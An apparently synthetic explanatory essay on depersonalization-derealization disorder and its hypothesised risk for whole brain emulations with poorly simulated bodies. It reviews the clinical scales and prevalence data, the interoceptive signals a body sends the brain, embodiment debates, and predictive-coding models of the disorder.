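# Depersonalization as a risk of poor simulated embodiment in emulated human minds

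## Depersonalization, bodily signals and the proposed risk to emulated minds

Depersonalization is the feeling of being detached from one's own body, thoughts, feelings or actions, as if observing them from outside. Derealization, which usually comes with it, is the feeling that the world is unreal, distant, foggy or dreamlike. Many people briefly have one or the other when exhausted or badly frightened. Psychiatrists diagnose depersonalization-derealization disorder (DPDR) when the feeling persists or keeps returning and causes real distress.

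Patients find the experience hard to put into words and often describe it through comparisons. *A cross-sectional survey on depersonalization/derealization and meditation-induced alterations of the self* opens with a patient who noticed hands and feet moving "as if they did not belong to me and were moving automatically". Another patient, who was usually moved by music, said that music now might as well be someone mincing potatoes, and added, "I seem to be walking about in a world I recognise but don't feel". Murphy (2023), in a review of the disorder's neurobiology, quotes a writer with DPDR who looked on at life "as if observing from the grave". Ludovic Dugas coined the word depersonalization in 1898.

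### Diagnosis and symptoms

Under the American Psychiatric Association's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder* (2013), a person has DPDR if they have persistent or recurrent experiences of depersonalization, derealization or both, and their reality testing, the ability to tell experience from fact, stays intact during them. The experiences must also cause significant distress or impair the person's social or working life, and no drug, medical condition or other mental disorder may account for them. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 entry, reproduced in Find-A-Code's *6B66 Depersonalization-derealization disorder* (2025), has much the same wording and explicitly excludes diseases of the nervous system and head injuries as causes.

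Intact reality testing separates DPDR from psychosis. A patient may feel like a robot but does not believe they are one. *Depersonalization/Derealization Disorder* (Spiegel, 2025) states that patients always know such feelings are not literally true, even if they obsess about whether they exist or repeatedly check that their perceptions are real. One of Murphy's patients reasoned, "I was not crazy because I knew that something was not right". This insight gives little comfort, because patients are fully aware that something has changed, and some fear permanent brain damage.

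The symptoms fall into four groups. Detachment from the self is the sense of watching one's own life go by, or of speaking and acting like an automaton. Altered body experience includes limbs that seem foreign, a body that feels weightless, and faded hunger, thirst or pain. Emotional numbing makes emotions feel less intense, so people stop feeling affection for their families or feel no fear when they would expect to. They often still show outward signs of emotion, and can laugh or weep while feeling nothing. The fourth group, a sense that the world is unreal, is the closest to what people call being "in a fog". A veil or a glass wall seems to separate the patient from everything else, objects look flat or too small, and familiar places look new.

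Sierra and Berrios (1996), in *The Cambridge Depersonalisation Scale*, turned complaints like these into a 29-item questionnaire. Respondents rate how often each experience occurred over the past six months, from 0 to 4, and how long it usually lasted, from 1 to 6, for a total score of 0 to 290. A score of 70 or more suggests the disorder. In a small validation study, *The Cambridge Depersonalization Scale* (2000), the scores separated 35 patients with the disorder from 22 people with anxiety disorders and 20 with temporal lobe epilepsy. Michal, Reuchlein and colleagues (2014), in *Striking Discrepancy of Anomalous Body Experiences with Normal Interoceptive Accuracy*, later found average scores of about 143 in 24 patients and about 6 in 26 healthy volunteers.

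Sierra, Baker and colleagues, in *Unpacking the depersonalization syndrome*, analysed 138 patients' answers on the scale to find items that rose and fell together. Four clusters accounted for 73.3 percent of the variance: anomalous body experience, emotional numbing, alienation from surroundings, and "anomalous subjective recall", which concerns disturbed memory. Detachment from the self did not form its own cluster. The nine items in the body cluster, as Michal and colleagues list them, include being a "detached observer" of oneself and moving like a robot, as well as feeling that one's limbs are not one's own.

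So patients who feel strange in their bodies also tend to feel like onlookers. A weakened sense of the body might make the self feel unreal, or some other cause might produce both experiences, and a factor analysis cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The nine items concern ownership, touch, movement and position, and none concerns heartbeat, breathing, hunger or temperature. The scale's item on lost hunger and thirst falls outside the cluster.

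### How common it is

Passing episodes are common, but exactly how common is uncertain. Spiegel estimates that 25 to 75 percent of the general population have had at least one, and *The Prevalence of Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder* (Yang, Millman and colleagues, 2022) gives 26 to 74 percent. The two ranges don't independently support each other, because both go back to a single 2004 review of studies published between 1966 and 2002.

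Reported rates of depersonalization depend heavily on the question asked. *Childhood and contemporaneous inflammation in depersonalisation and derealisation* reports on a British birth cohort whose members were asked whether they had ever felt unreal as a person, or felt that they stood outside the world of the living. At age 12, 8 percent said yes, and 5 percent said yes to a similar question about the world seeming like a stage set. At 17 and 24 the figures were about 3 to 4 percent. Among the same people, the share who have ever had an experience cannot fall with age, so some participants had presumably forgotten their earlier episodes or come to think of them differently, and some may have left the study.

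The disorder itself is much rarer. Yang and colleagues reviewed 23 studies that used a diagnostic interview or a questionnaire with a clinical cut-off, and estimated that about 1 percent of the general population has it, though estimates varied between studies.

| People studied | Number | Method | Share with DPDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults in the community | 658 | Clinical interview | 0.8% |
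| Germans aged 35–74 | 13,182 | Two-item Cambridge scale | 0.76% |
| Germans aged 14–90 | 1,287 | Nine-item Cambridge scale | 1.9% |
| Israeli students, friends and family | 103 | Clinical interview | 9.7% |
| US undergraduates | 198 | Full Cambridge scale | 11% |
| German pupils aged 12–18 | 3,809 | Two-item Cambridge scale | 11.9% |

Age seems to matter more than method. The older Germans and the German pupils answered the same two items with the same cut-off, and the pupils' rate was about fifteen times higher. Either young people have more depersonalization or they interpret the questions differently. Rates are higher still among psychiatric patients, at 5 to 20 percent of outpatients and 17.5 to 41.9 percent of inpatients. *Dispositional Traits, Characteristic Adaptations, and Narrative Identity Reconstructions* suggests that even the 1 percent figure may be too low. Michal, Adler and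 colleagues (2016) point out in *A case series of 223 patients with depersonalization-derealization syndrome* that doctors in Germany record the diagnosis far less often than surveys would predict.

### Bodily signals and the insula

Exteroception is the sensing of the world outside the body through sight, hearing, touch, smell and taste. Interoception is the brain's sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breathing, hunger and temperature. People are usually aware of only a few of these internal signals, but a long tradition of theory holds that emotions depend on them. On this view, part of being afraid is feeling one's heart pound.

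The insula, a folded region of cortex deep in the groove above the temporal lobe, receives interoceptive signals. Murphy's review describes a progression from back to front, in which the posterior insula registers changes in the body, the middle insula helps translate them into emotion, and activity in the anterior insula rises with people's awareness of inner sensations and with the emotion they report. Most of this evidence comes from brain scans, which show that activity and experience vary together but not which causes the other. Studies of people with insular damage could help settle this, but they are scarce. The insula is relevant to DPDR because scans have found less insular activity in patients than in healthy people when both look at unpleasant pictures, and because patients complain that their bodies and their emotions both feel faded.

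### Whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its internal causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a diary. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the author's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing, because it would contain the mechanisms that produced the diary. One inference is that an emulation could also malfunction in the ways a human brain does. If it wrote "I feel unreal", the cause might be the same process that produces the complaint in people, whereas a diary model might write the phrase because it was in the diary.

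Nobody has emulated a human brain. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers had models of the worm *C. elegans* with simulated bodies that reproduced specific behaviours, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly that reproduced the activity of known circuits. Coupling such models to a body and an interactive environment was not yet standard practice. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, argue that a human emulation would need a body, either simulated or robotic, because higher thought is too entangled with the brain's sensory and motor systems to run without one. A simulated body is a program that turns the emulated brain's motor and autonomic output into bodily states and sends sensory signals back.

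Some people want to use emulations to make advanced AI safer. They argue that an AI built from scratch may not share human values, whereas an emulated person would have them from the start. Copies of trusted people could then supervise powerful AI systems, do research on them, or serve as the starting point for building them. Anna Salamon presented an early version of this argument, developed with Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* describes a workshop on the idea that 60 experts attended in Berkeley in May 2024.

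Some people, including some in the field, doubt the case for brain emulation. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* was written by someone who took up brain emulation mainly to limit the harms of advanced AI and is now less certain that it would. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that the partial emulations that must come first would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that one emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and would probably arrive well after AI systems that outclass it. The memo also warns that a slightly inaccurate model could produce somebody "effectively drunk or insane", since drugs and small genetic differences change personality and judgement in ordinary people.

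DPDR would be a subtler failure than either. An emulated person with intact reality testing would know the facts and could seem well in conversation, while no longer feeling fear or affection in the ordinary way. It is unclear how much this would damage the person's judgement. Spiegel notes that some patients have only minimal impairment if they keep their minds busy, while others become disabled. But a trusted human is appealing because of their normal feelings and judgement, and numbness would put both in doubt.

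### The proposed chain

The hypothesis that a poor simulated body could bring this about consists of five claims.

1. The simulated body sends the emulated brain thin bodily signals, meaning interoceptive input that is missing, constant, mismatched or unresponsive to what the brain does.
2. With so little to go on, the brain's sense of its own body weakens.
3. Emotion goes numb and the self feels unreal.
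4. The state becomes chronic instead of passing, as most episodes in healthy people do.
5. Nobody notices.

No published work appears to argue for all five. The chain connects the clinical literature on DPDR to the literature on emulation by inference. The nearest precedent is *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which predicts "progressive depersonalization" in a person whose brain is gradually replaced by artificial parts. It gives artificial limbs as a mild real-world analogue. Between 90 and 98 percent of amputees feel a vivid phantom of the lost limb, and new users find a prosthesis unnatural. One compared it to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". Results improve when surgeons reroute the severed nerves into living muscle and skin.

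The paper concludes that integration depends on biological tissue. But an ordinary prosthesis sends the brain no nerve signals, and the surgery restores some, so the limb may feel dead because those signals are missing. That explanation would support the claim that reduced signals weaken the sense of the body. It would not show that they make the self feel unreal, which is very different from a limb feeling foreign.

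Each of the five claims depends on those before it, which lowers the probability that all of them hold. If, for illustration, each had a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance that all five held would be about 17 percent. Harm does not require all five, however, because an emulated person who felt numb and unreal would be badly off even if the state lifted within a day or an engineer spotted it at once. This assumes that emulations have experiences, which Linssen and Lemmens take as a premise. If emulations have none, the third claim describes only a change in what an emulation reports and how it behaves, which would still matter to anyone relying on its judgement.

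Applying the evidence from patients to emulations also means reasoning from a fault in the brain to a fault in the body. Doctors diagnose DPDR only after ruling out other medical causes, so the typical patient has an ordinary body and a brain that somehow fails to make it feel like their own. The emulation in the hypothesis has a good copy of a healthy brain, attached to a body that sends too few signals. Under a strict reading of either manual, it might not even qualify for the diagnosis, because its faulty body would explain the symptoms.

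## What a simulated body would have to send to the brain

The signals a living body sends to the brain are the standard for judging whether a simulated body sends too little. The fastest travel along nerves. The vagus nerve connects the brainstem with the heart, lungs and gut, and most of its fibres carry signals to the brain. The smaller glossopharyngeal nerve carries signals from blood-pressure and oxygen sensors in the neck. Nerves from the skin, muscles and many organs enter the spinal cord, which relays their signals to the brain. The blood also carries signals. Hormones, sugar, salt and carbon dioxide act directly on neurons in the brain, many of them in the hypothalamus, a small region at the brain's base that regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature.

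| Signal | Route to the brain | How fast it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and blood pressure | Stretch sensors in the large arteries, through the vagus and glossopharyngeal nerves | With every beat |
| Breathing | Lungs through the vagus, chest muscles through the spinal cord | With every breath |
| Oxygen and carbon dioxide | Sensors in the neck through the glossopharyngeal nerve; carbon dioxide also directly from the blood | Seconds to minutes |
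| Stomach and gut | Fullness and food chemistry through the vagus, most pain through the spinal cord, gut hormones in the blood | Seconds to hours |
| Temperature | Skin through the spinal cord, core temperature directly from the blood | Seconds for skin, minutes to hours for the core |
| Pain | Mostly through the spinal cord | Under a second for a cut, days for inflammation |
| Hormones | Blood | Minutes for stress hormones, weeks for sex hormones |
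| Sugar and salt | Blood, with some sugar sensing in the gut and liver through the vagus | Minutes to hours |
| Immune signals | Blood and the vagus | Hours to days |

The blood and nerve routes to the brain overlap. When a person is frightened, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, but very little of it gets from the blood into the brain. The brain detects it mainly through nerve signals about its effects on the body, such as a harder heartbeat. If a simulated body had adrenaline in its blood but sent no nerve signals from its heart, the brain would miss most of the adrenaline. Cortisol, another stress hormone, enters the brain easily. It peaks roughly 20 to 30 minutes after the stress begins and can alter neurons for hours.

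The signals also depend on one another. The heart usually speeds up a little as a person breathes in and slows as they breathe out. A programmer who simulated the heart and lungs accurately, but as separate programs, would have to add this link deliberately.

### The loop between brain and body

The brain causes many of the bodily changes it then senses. When a person stands up, blood drains towards the legs and the pressure in the neck falls, so the arterial sensors there fire less often. Within a beat or two, the brainstem reduces the vagus nerve signals that constantly slow the heart, and the heart speeds up. Over the next several seconds, other nerves tighten the blood vessels. The pressure recovers, the sensors fire more often, and the correction fades.

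Slower loops work through feeling and behaviour. When the blood becomes too salty, the hypothalamus helps produce thirst, and the person drinks. Thirst fades within minutes, before most of the water has reached the blood, because nerves from the mouth, throat and gut have already signalled to the brain that the person is drinking. An emulation whose body model had salty blood but no throat or gut would presumably still feel thirsty after drinking.

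To close these loops, a simulated body has to receive the signals the brain sends to the organs as well as those it sends to the muscles. It then has to compute the new state of the heart, lungs and blood, and convert it into the firing of each nerve and the concentration of each chemical that reaches the brain. A programmer could easily overlook the signals to the organs, since a simulated body can walk and talk without them.

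### What the 2008 roadmap proposed

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a technical plan for emulating a human brain with three programs, one each for the brain, the body and the surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom say the signals to the brain might include some information about the body's state, such as its glucose level.

They argued that the level of detail the body needs depends on the goal. An "adequate" simulation gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act. A "convincing" one feels the same, or nearly the same, as the original body. They thought that early emulations would need only an adequate body, and concluded that the body was unlikely to be a major bottleneck.

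They expected simple models to cover much of what goes on inside the body. Medicine already had fairly simple programs that accurately simulated blood oxygen, and these might be enough to link exertion to the state of the brain. Anyone who wanted a realistic response to hunger and eating could use simple nutrient and hormone models. They also held that an emulation would have to simulate some of the body's chemistry, because it acts on the brain through hormones, salt and blood gases, for example. The human body contains perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 kinds of small molecule, and their levels mostly change over seconds or longer, so the chemistry would be simple compared with the brain.

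Simulating the body would also take little computing power compared with the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a complete body would need around 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Their estimate for the brain was 10<sup>18</sup> if each neuron is a simple spiking unit, and 10<sup>22</sup> if the model follows the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches. The body would therefore need between a ten-thousandth and a hundred-millionth of the brain's computing power. They reached the body figure by scaling up a simulation of the muscles in an arm, so most of it goes to making flesh bulge and slide realistically. Heartbeat, breathing and blood chemistry would presumably need far less. A shortage of computing power is therefore unlikely to be the reason if an emulation's bodily signals are sparse.

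Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap discussed mental health mainly in relation to the simulated environment. They wrote that convincing environments might be necessary "only if the long‐term mental well‐being" of emulated people was at stake. They thought a person might adapt to an adequate environment but would probably find it confining or short of stimulation. They also cited research from 1966, in which people deprived of sensation or movement developed intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days, as a reason why emulated people would need a body and communication in the long run. But their chapter on the body does not mention the heartbeat or nerve signals from the gut, and they suggested that pain from simulated inflammation might be unnecessary realism.

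A simulated body could meet the adequate standard even if it made an emulated person feel numb and unreal, because that person might still function and act.

A scan of the brain alone would also lose what the spinal cord has learned. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an emulated brain might adapt to a generic spinal cord, but that this could take months of subjective time, during which the simulated body would be essentially paralysed. They raised a similar concern about the ganglia of the autonomic nervous system, the clusters of nerve cells that relay signals between the brain and the organs. Signals from even an excellent model of a heart might therefore reach the brain through unfamiliar wiring. Including the person's own spinal cord would add very little work, since it has only about 13.5 million neurons.

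### Brain emulation at the end of 2026

In their 2025 review of the field, Zanichelli and colleagues define embodiment as the ability to encode external stimuli into neural activity and decode that activity into actions. By that definition, a brain model with eyes and legs is embodied even if it has no pulse. But in an overview of the steps to an emulation, they add that hormones and neuropeptides (small signalling molecules) have to be encoded along with light and sound. They leave consciousness and the preservation of personality outside their scope, so they do not discuss whether an emulated person would feel like themselves.

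The models built so far concern movement and the outer senses. OpenWorm, a volunteer-driven simulation of the worm *C. elegans* that began in 2011, passes signals from the simulated neurons to the body but, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, not from the body back to the neurons. BAAIWorm, which followed in 2024, adds feedback from the body. Its 136 detailed neurons control a body with 96 muscles, the body moves through simulated fluid, and what the worm senses there affects its next move. The model reproduces the zigzag path a worm takes toward a chemical that attracts it.

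Work on the fruit fly has gone further because researchers have a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of its brain. A 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues, which covers more than 127,000 neurons, got 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions right. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and it leaves out most of the chemicals that adjust how a real brain responds. Other teams built accurate simulated fly bodies that walk and fly, mostly controlled by artificial neural networks that don't resemble a fly's brain.

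In March 2026 the company Eon Systems joined Shiu's brain model to one of those bodies. The simulated fly finds food by taste, stops to groom off imaginary dust, and then eats. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which connect the brain to the nerve cord, control the direction and speed of pre-trained movement programs. Vision reaches the brain model but has little effect on behaviour so far. The company acknowledges that internal state, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing, although hunger, arousal and mating state all change how a living fly reacts to the same stimulus.

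The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026. It traces how the central nervous system interacts with the rest of the body, which earlier maps had left out. In November a team at the Janelia research campus in Virginia presented a model that links each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, as 许 (2026) reported in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, an article for a Chinese science newspaper. The team also connected thousands of bristles and other sensors to the neurons that carry their signals. When the simulated fly turned left or right, a group of its descending neurons produced activity like that of living flies making similar movements.

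Good behaviour is weak evidence that the right signals are reaching the brain. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports on a model in which Bing Brunton and her team attached a worm's brain to a fly's body. Brunton said that deep reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program by rewarding good results, can capture fly behaviour "really well" even when the model is biologically unrealistic. Such training can presumably also compensate for poor signals to the brain, so a lively simulated body would not show that its brain was receiving good ones. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the popular fly-brain demonstrations whose source he could check had no full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title had overlearned a single music track and made little use of what it saw.

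The Allen Institute in Seattle reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly in three to eight years and of a human brain in a few decades. That leaves time to decide what a human emulation's body should contain, but researchers are forming their habits by emulating animals whose inner life nobody is trying to preserve.

### Whether a brain could do without a body

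The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that a brain kept alive in a vat, with no signals to or from a body, would not have a normal mind. On his account, brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and the mind is built on the brain's continuous representation of the body's changing state. He conceded that such a brain might have some mind if a scientist stimulated its cut nerves as a body would, but only because the stimulation would substitute for the body. He also doubted that the artificial signals would realistically match a living body's.

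In *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010), Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson considered what a vat would have to do for a brain kept inside it. It would have to supply energy and remove waste, as circulating blood does, and adjust from moment to moment to the brain's constant spontaneous activity. It would also have to link movement to sensation as a body in a real environment does. They concluded that such a vat would be a surrogate body, so imagining a brain in a vat does not show that a brain alone is enough for experience.

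Linssen and Lemmens distinguish the body's role in keeping the brain alive from its role in connecting the brain to the world, and point out that an emulated brain doesn't need the first because it needs no oxygen or food. They think the connection would be feasible to build, because the code that peripheral nerves use is relatively simple and well understood. But the working devices they cite as evidence deal with movement, the outer senses and limb position, and none carries signals from the heart or gut.

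Separating the body's signals from its life support works better for nerves than for blood. Glucose is both a fuel and a signal that neurons in the hypothalamus respond to. An emulated neuron doesn't need the fuel, but a programmer who deletes glucose for that reason deletes the signal too. The simulation wouldn't crash, because the simulated cells would go on firing. In a living person, the signal never disappears while the brain keeps working, because a brain that stopped getting glucose would fail within minutes.

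Philosophers such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object to reasoning like the surrogate-body argument on the grounds that one thing can be necessary for another without being part of it. A brain may need bodily input to think even if the body is not part of the mind. This distinction matters much more for theories of consciousness than for engineers, who have to provide the input either way.

Damasio himself proposed that the brain can sometimes skip the body and run an "as if" version of a bodily state, so that a person feels some of the fear without the pounding heart. An emulated brain would inherit this ability along with a lifetime of experience of its old body, and it might rely on both for a while. It is unknown whether the ability would last through years without real bodily signals.

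Zanichelli and colleagues describe a dispute over how closely a simulated body must match the original to preserve personal identity. Those who want a faithful copy argue that a person's skills are tuned to their own limbs, and that hormones and metabolism shape their temperament and drives. Their opponents reply that lasting memories and personality are in the brain, while the rest of the body mostly supplies passing states such as moods. They add that people who lose limbs or organs, or have their cochleas replaced, remain themselves. They conclude that an adequate body is enough, provided the brain can adapt to it.

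That reply may well be right about identity, but it does not rule out depersonalization. Patients with DPDR know who they are, and an emulated person could likewise pass every test of being the same person and still feel like a stranger to themselves.

### Four ways for signals to be thin

A simulated body does not need to copy every organ to meet these requirements. However, four kinds of shortcut would give the brain poorer signals than a living body does. These categories are specific to this analysis and are not standard terms.

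| Kind of thin signal | What the brain receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing along that route | No nerve signals from the gut |
| Constant | A signal that never changes | Blood sugar fixed at a healthy level |
| Mismatched | A changing signal with the wrong content or timing | Another person's hormone levels, or a heartbeat that arrives late |
| Unresponsive | A signal that ignores the brain's output | A pulse that stays calm when the person is terrified |

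The brain can interpret a missing signal as a sign that something is wrong. Pressure sensors in the arteries fire continually in a healthy person at rest, and the brainstem treats a drop in their firing as a drop in blood pressure. If a simulated body left those nerves silent, the emulated brain would probably respond as if its pressure had collapsed, and signal the heart to beat faster even if the simulation had no heart. Leaving out a signal that is normally silent, such as pain from an uninjured hand, would make no difference until the hand was injured.

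How much a constant signal leaves out depends on how much the signal varies in a living body. Blood salt barely changes in a healthy person, so a programmer could hold it constant without much loss, at least until the emulated person ate something salty. But a heart that beat exactly once a second all day would be quite unlike a real one, whose intervals between beats vary even during rest.

Mismatched content is likely whenever the simulated body is generic. For example, someone who had a slow resting pulse and cold hands might wake up as an emulation with an average pulse and hands of average temperature. Mismatched timing could arise if the brain and body programs exchange data too infrequently, or if the emulation runs slower than a living brain, as Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations might. Engineers could slow a simulated body to match, but a robot body would still fall at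 the usual speed.

Unresponsive signals can be hard to spot because they may look perfectly normal. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a proposal to record normal activity in the spinal cord and along the nerves to the brain, and to use the recordings to test body models and compare versions of an emulation. If such a recording were played to an emulated brain in place of a working body, the pulse and breathing would vary naturally and fit each other, and they might briefly suit the person's mood. But if the person took fright, the recorded heartbeat would not respond, and the signal would also become mismatched with the person's state.

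Designers might also reduce the body's signals out of kindness. Hunger, nausea, breathlessness and pain are unpleasant, and an emulated person has no tissue for them to protect. Software could switch off each of them, and few people would object to losing any single one. A designer who removed enough of them would have deliberately built a body whose signals are absent or constant.

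## How bodily signals come to feel like a real self

According to most recent theories of DPDR, the brain compares bodily signals with its own predictions, and what a person feels depends on the result rather than directly on the signals. A fault in this process could make the self feel unreal even when the body is normal. The theories differ on where the fault lies.

### Prediction, error and precision

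They share the idea of predictive coding, according to which the brain constantly predicts the signals it is about to receive and uses the incoming signals mainly to correct its predictions. These predictions are neural activity, not conscious thoughts. People climbing stairs rarely think about their pulse, but their brain speeds up their heart as it moves their legs, so it can predict the faster beat. Prediction error is the difference between the signal the brain expects and the one it receives. The error is small on the stairs, but large if the heart pounds just as hard while the person sits at a desk.

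According to the theory, this happens at many levels at once. Higher areas of the brain send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower areas send back only the errors. The brain can reduce an error by revising its prediction or through what theorists call active inference, which means acting to make the signal match the prediction. When someone's body is warmer than the brain predicts, the person sweats or moves into the shade, and the error shrinks.

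How much a signal counts depends on its precision, the reliability the brain assigns to it, which equals one divided by the signal's variance. Someone crossing a familiar room in the dark relies on memory of where the furniture is, because their eyes tell them little. In a bright, unfamiliar room they rely on their eyes. If the uncertainty in both the prediction and the signal follows a bell curve, the best estimate is an average weighted by precision:

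estimate = (precision of prediction × predicted value + precision of signal × sensed value) ÷ (precision of prediction + precision of signal)

Suppose the brain expects a heart rate of 70 beats per minute, while signals from the chest and arteries indicate 120. If both have a variance of 25, they should get equal weight, and the estimate is 95. If the signal's variance rises ninefold to 225, its precision falls to a tenth of the total, so the estimate moves only a tenth of the way from 70 towards 120, to 75. The heart is still beating at 120 and the nerves still transmit that signal, but it has little effect on the estimate.

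The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what theorists call interoceptive silencing, a proposed process in which the brain treats bodily signals as unreliable and stops using them in higher processing. This can happen even when the nerves work normally.

### Vague predictions and the sense of presence

*An Interoceptive Predictive Coding Model of Conscious Presence* (Seth, Suzuki and Critchley, 2012) applies these ideas to presence, the sense that the world is real and that one is really in it. In this model, presence arises when the brain successfully predicts informative interoceptive signals. Some of those signals result from the brain's own commands to the heart and other organs, and others from what the person sees and hears, as when the pulse quickens at the sight of a snarling dog.

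Seth and colleagues hold that correctly predicting bodily signals produces presence only if the signals are informative. A brain that received no bodily signals could predict "no signal" and be right every time, but in their view this would not produce presence. The signals have to vary with what the person does and encounters, so a simulated body that sent no signals, or constant ones, would not be enough.

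A second part of the model predicts the sensory results of a person's own movements. When its predictions are correct, they produce the sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts. This part is at a higher level than the presence part and also predicts how the body will react to the movement's results. The two parts can fail separately. According to the paper, people with DPDR do not usually have disorders of agency such as alien hand syndrome, in which a hand seems to act by itself.

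On this account, emotions also come from predictions. In a 1962 experiment, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected volunteers with adrenaline and put them in a room with an actor. The volunteers tended to become angry if the actor behaved irritably and elated if the actor was cheerful. The drug was the same, so the feeling seems to have depended on how the brain explained its effects. Seth and colleagues go further, arguing that the brain's predictions about the body make up the content of an emotion.

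"An Interoceptive Predictive Coding Model of Conscious Presence" attributes anxiety to persistently large errors in predicting the body, and DPDR to imprecise predictions. The second idea comes from research on schizophrenia, where patients who believe that someone else controls their movements seem to predict the results only vaguely. The paper suggests that vague predictions suppress errors heavily and indiscriminately, which would explain why scans have found the anterior insula underactive in people with DPDR.

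Vague predictions would not obviously cause this suppression. In the heart-rate example, raising the prediction's variance to 225 while leaving the signal's at 25 moves the estimate from 95 to 115. The vaguer the prediction, the more the signal counts, so a person with vague predictions ought to feel their body more. The paper contains no equations and does not explain how vague predictions would cause suppression.

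*Past and Future Explanations for Depersonalization and Derealization Disorder* (Gatus, Jamieson and Stevenson, 2022) proposes that the brain makes up for vague predictions about the body by relying on sight, hearing and the sense of position. Large, rapidly changing prediction errors, as during severe physical trauma, prevent the brain from settling on any prediction and are too erratic to learn from. As a result, both the predictions and the bodily signals they are compared with become unreliable.

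They compare this to the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter strokes a volunteer's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand in sync, and many volunteers start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. The sight of the rubber hand has outweighed the felt position of the real one. People who report more depersonalization also report a stronger illusion. Adding a third source to the heart-rate example shows how this would work inside the body. Suppose the sight of a quiet room suggests a rate of 70, also with a variance of 25. If the variances of the bodily prediction and the bodily signal both rise to 225, the combined estimate is about 74.5. That is almost exactly the result of silencing, but here the brain has also become less sure of its predictions.

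Gatus and colleagues also predict an order of symptoms. As bodily predictions become less precise, the brain first attributes the strangeness to the outside world, and the person experiences derealization. When the outside world alone can no longer explain the prediction errors, the person experiences depersonalization as well, and eventually depersonalization replaces derealization. They acknowledge that this last step seems counterintuitive, and suggest that people with severe depersonalization may still have derealization but be too detached to report it. This makes the prediction hard to test, because the theory could explain a severely affected patient's answer whether or not they reported derealization.

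It is uncertain how far any of this describes real brains. The best evidence for predictive coding concerns vision. The visual cortex responds less to a picture when it is repeated. This might just be fatigue, but the effect disappeared when Egner and colleagues made repeats unlikely in a 2008 experiment. For the body, the evidence that Seth and colleagues had was mostly indirect. False feedback about volunteers' bodily state increased activity in the right anterior insula, as one would expect if that region compares predicted signals with actual ones. They listed direct evidence of bodily prediction there as a key test still to come. More recent studies of rodents suggest that the anterior insula keeps a running estimate of the body's state and uses it to predict future states.

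### Silencing in a simulation

*Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* (Saini, Ponzo and colleagues, 2022) models interoceptive silencing in a computer simulation. The simulated agent, which stands in for a person, has ten sensory channels. Seven carry signals from inside the body and three from outside. The agent tries to work out whether it is safe or in danger, and it strongly prefers to be safe. Safety normally goes with readings of about 20 on every channel and danger with readings of about 80, in arbitrary units.

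1. The seven bodily channels read 80 while the three outer ones stay at 20. This represents a racing heart with no visible threat, as in a panic attack.
2. The agent has two ordinary responses, such as fighting or fleeing, but assigns them no chance of changing what it senses. It is, in effect, trapped.
3. A third response, dissociation, does not change the signals either. It multiplies the variance of the bodily channels by a factor above 1, which the researchers set to 100.
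4. The agent scores the three responses and picks the best.
5. Whichever response it picks becomes a little more habitual.

Each response gets a penalty for every channel, which is the sum of two terms: half the logarithm of the channel's variance, and the squared error divided by twice the variance. Dissociation raises the variance, which increases the first term and shrinks the second. When the errors are small, this adds uncertainty for little gain, but when they are large, dissociation is a very good choice. Habit adds a further penalty to responses the agent has rarely used.

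With the published settings, a bodily channel that reads 80 produces an estimate of 68 if the agent assumes it is safe. Seven such estimates would soon outweigh the three calm channels and convince the agent that it was in danger. Once the agent dissociates, the same reading produces an estimate of only about 22, and the agent still concludes that it is safe.

To simulate an episode, the researchers raised the bodily readings quickly, held them steady and let them fall slowly. They later converted the results into realistic heart rates to make them easier to read. At first the agent's estimate rose with the heart rate, but above a certain threshold it dropped back to a normal value and stayed there while the heart kept racing. The response was nearly always either fully on or fully off.

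Over the agent's first 50 episodes, the heart rate needed to set off an episode fell, and the episodes grew longer. Both changes follow from the habit rule. The agent starts with a count of 100 for each ordinary response and 1 for dissociation, so the initial probability of dissociating is about 0.5 percent. After dozens of episodes, the count for dissociation reaches 50 and the probability reaches 20 percent. The habit penalty for dissociating has then shrunk, so smaller errors can trigger it, and the agent takes longer to switch back as its heart slows. This matches the usual course of the disorder, in which chronic patients have longer episodes.

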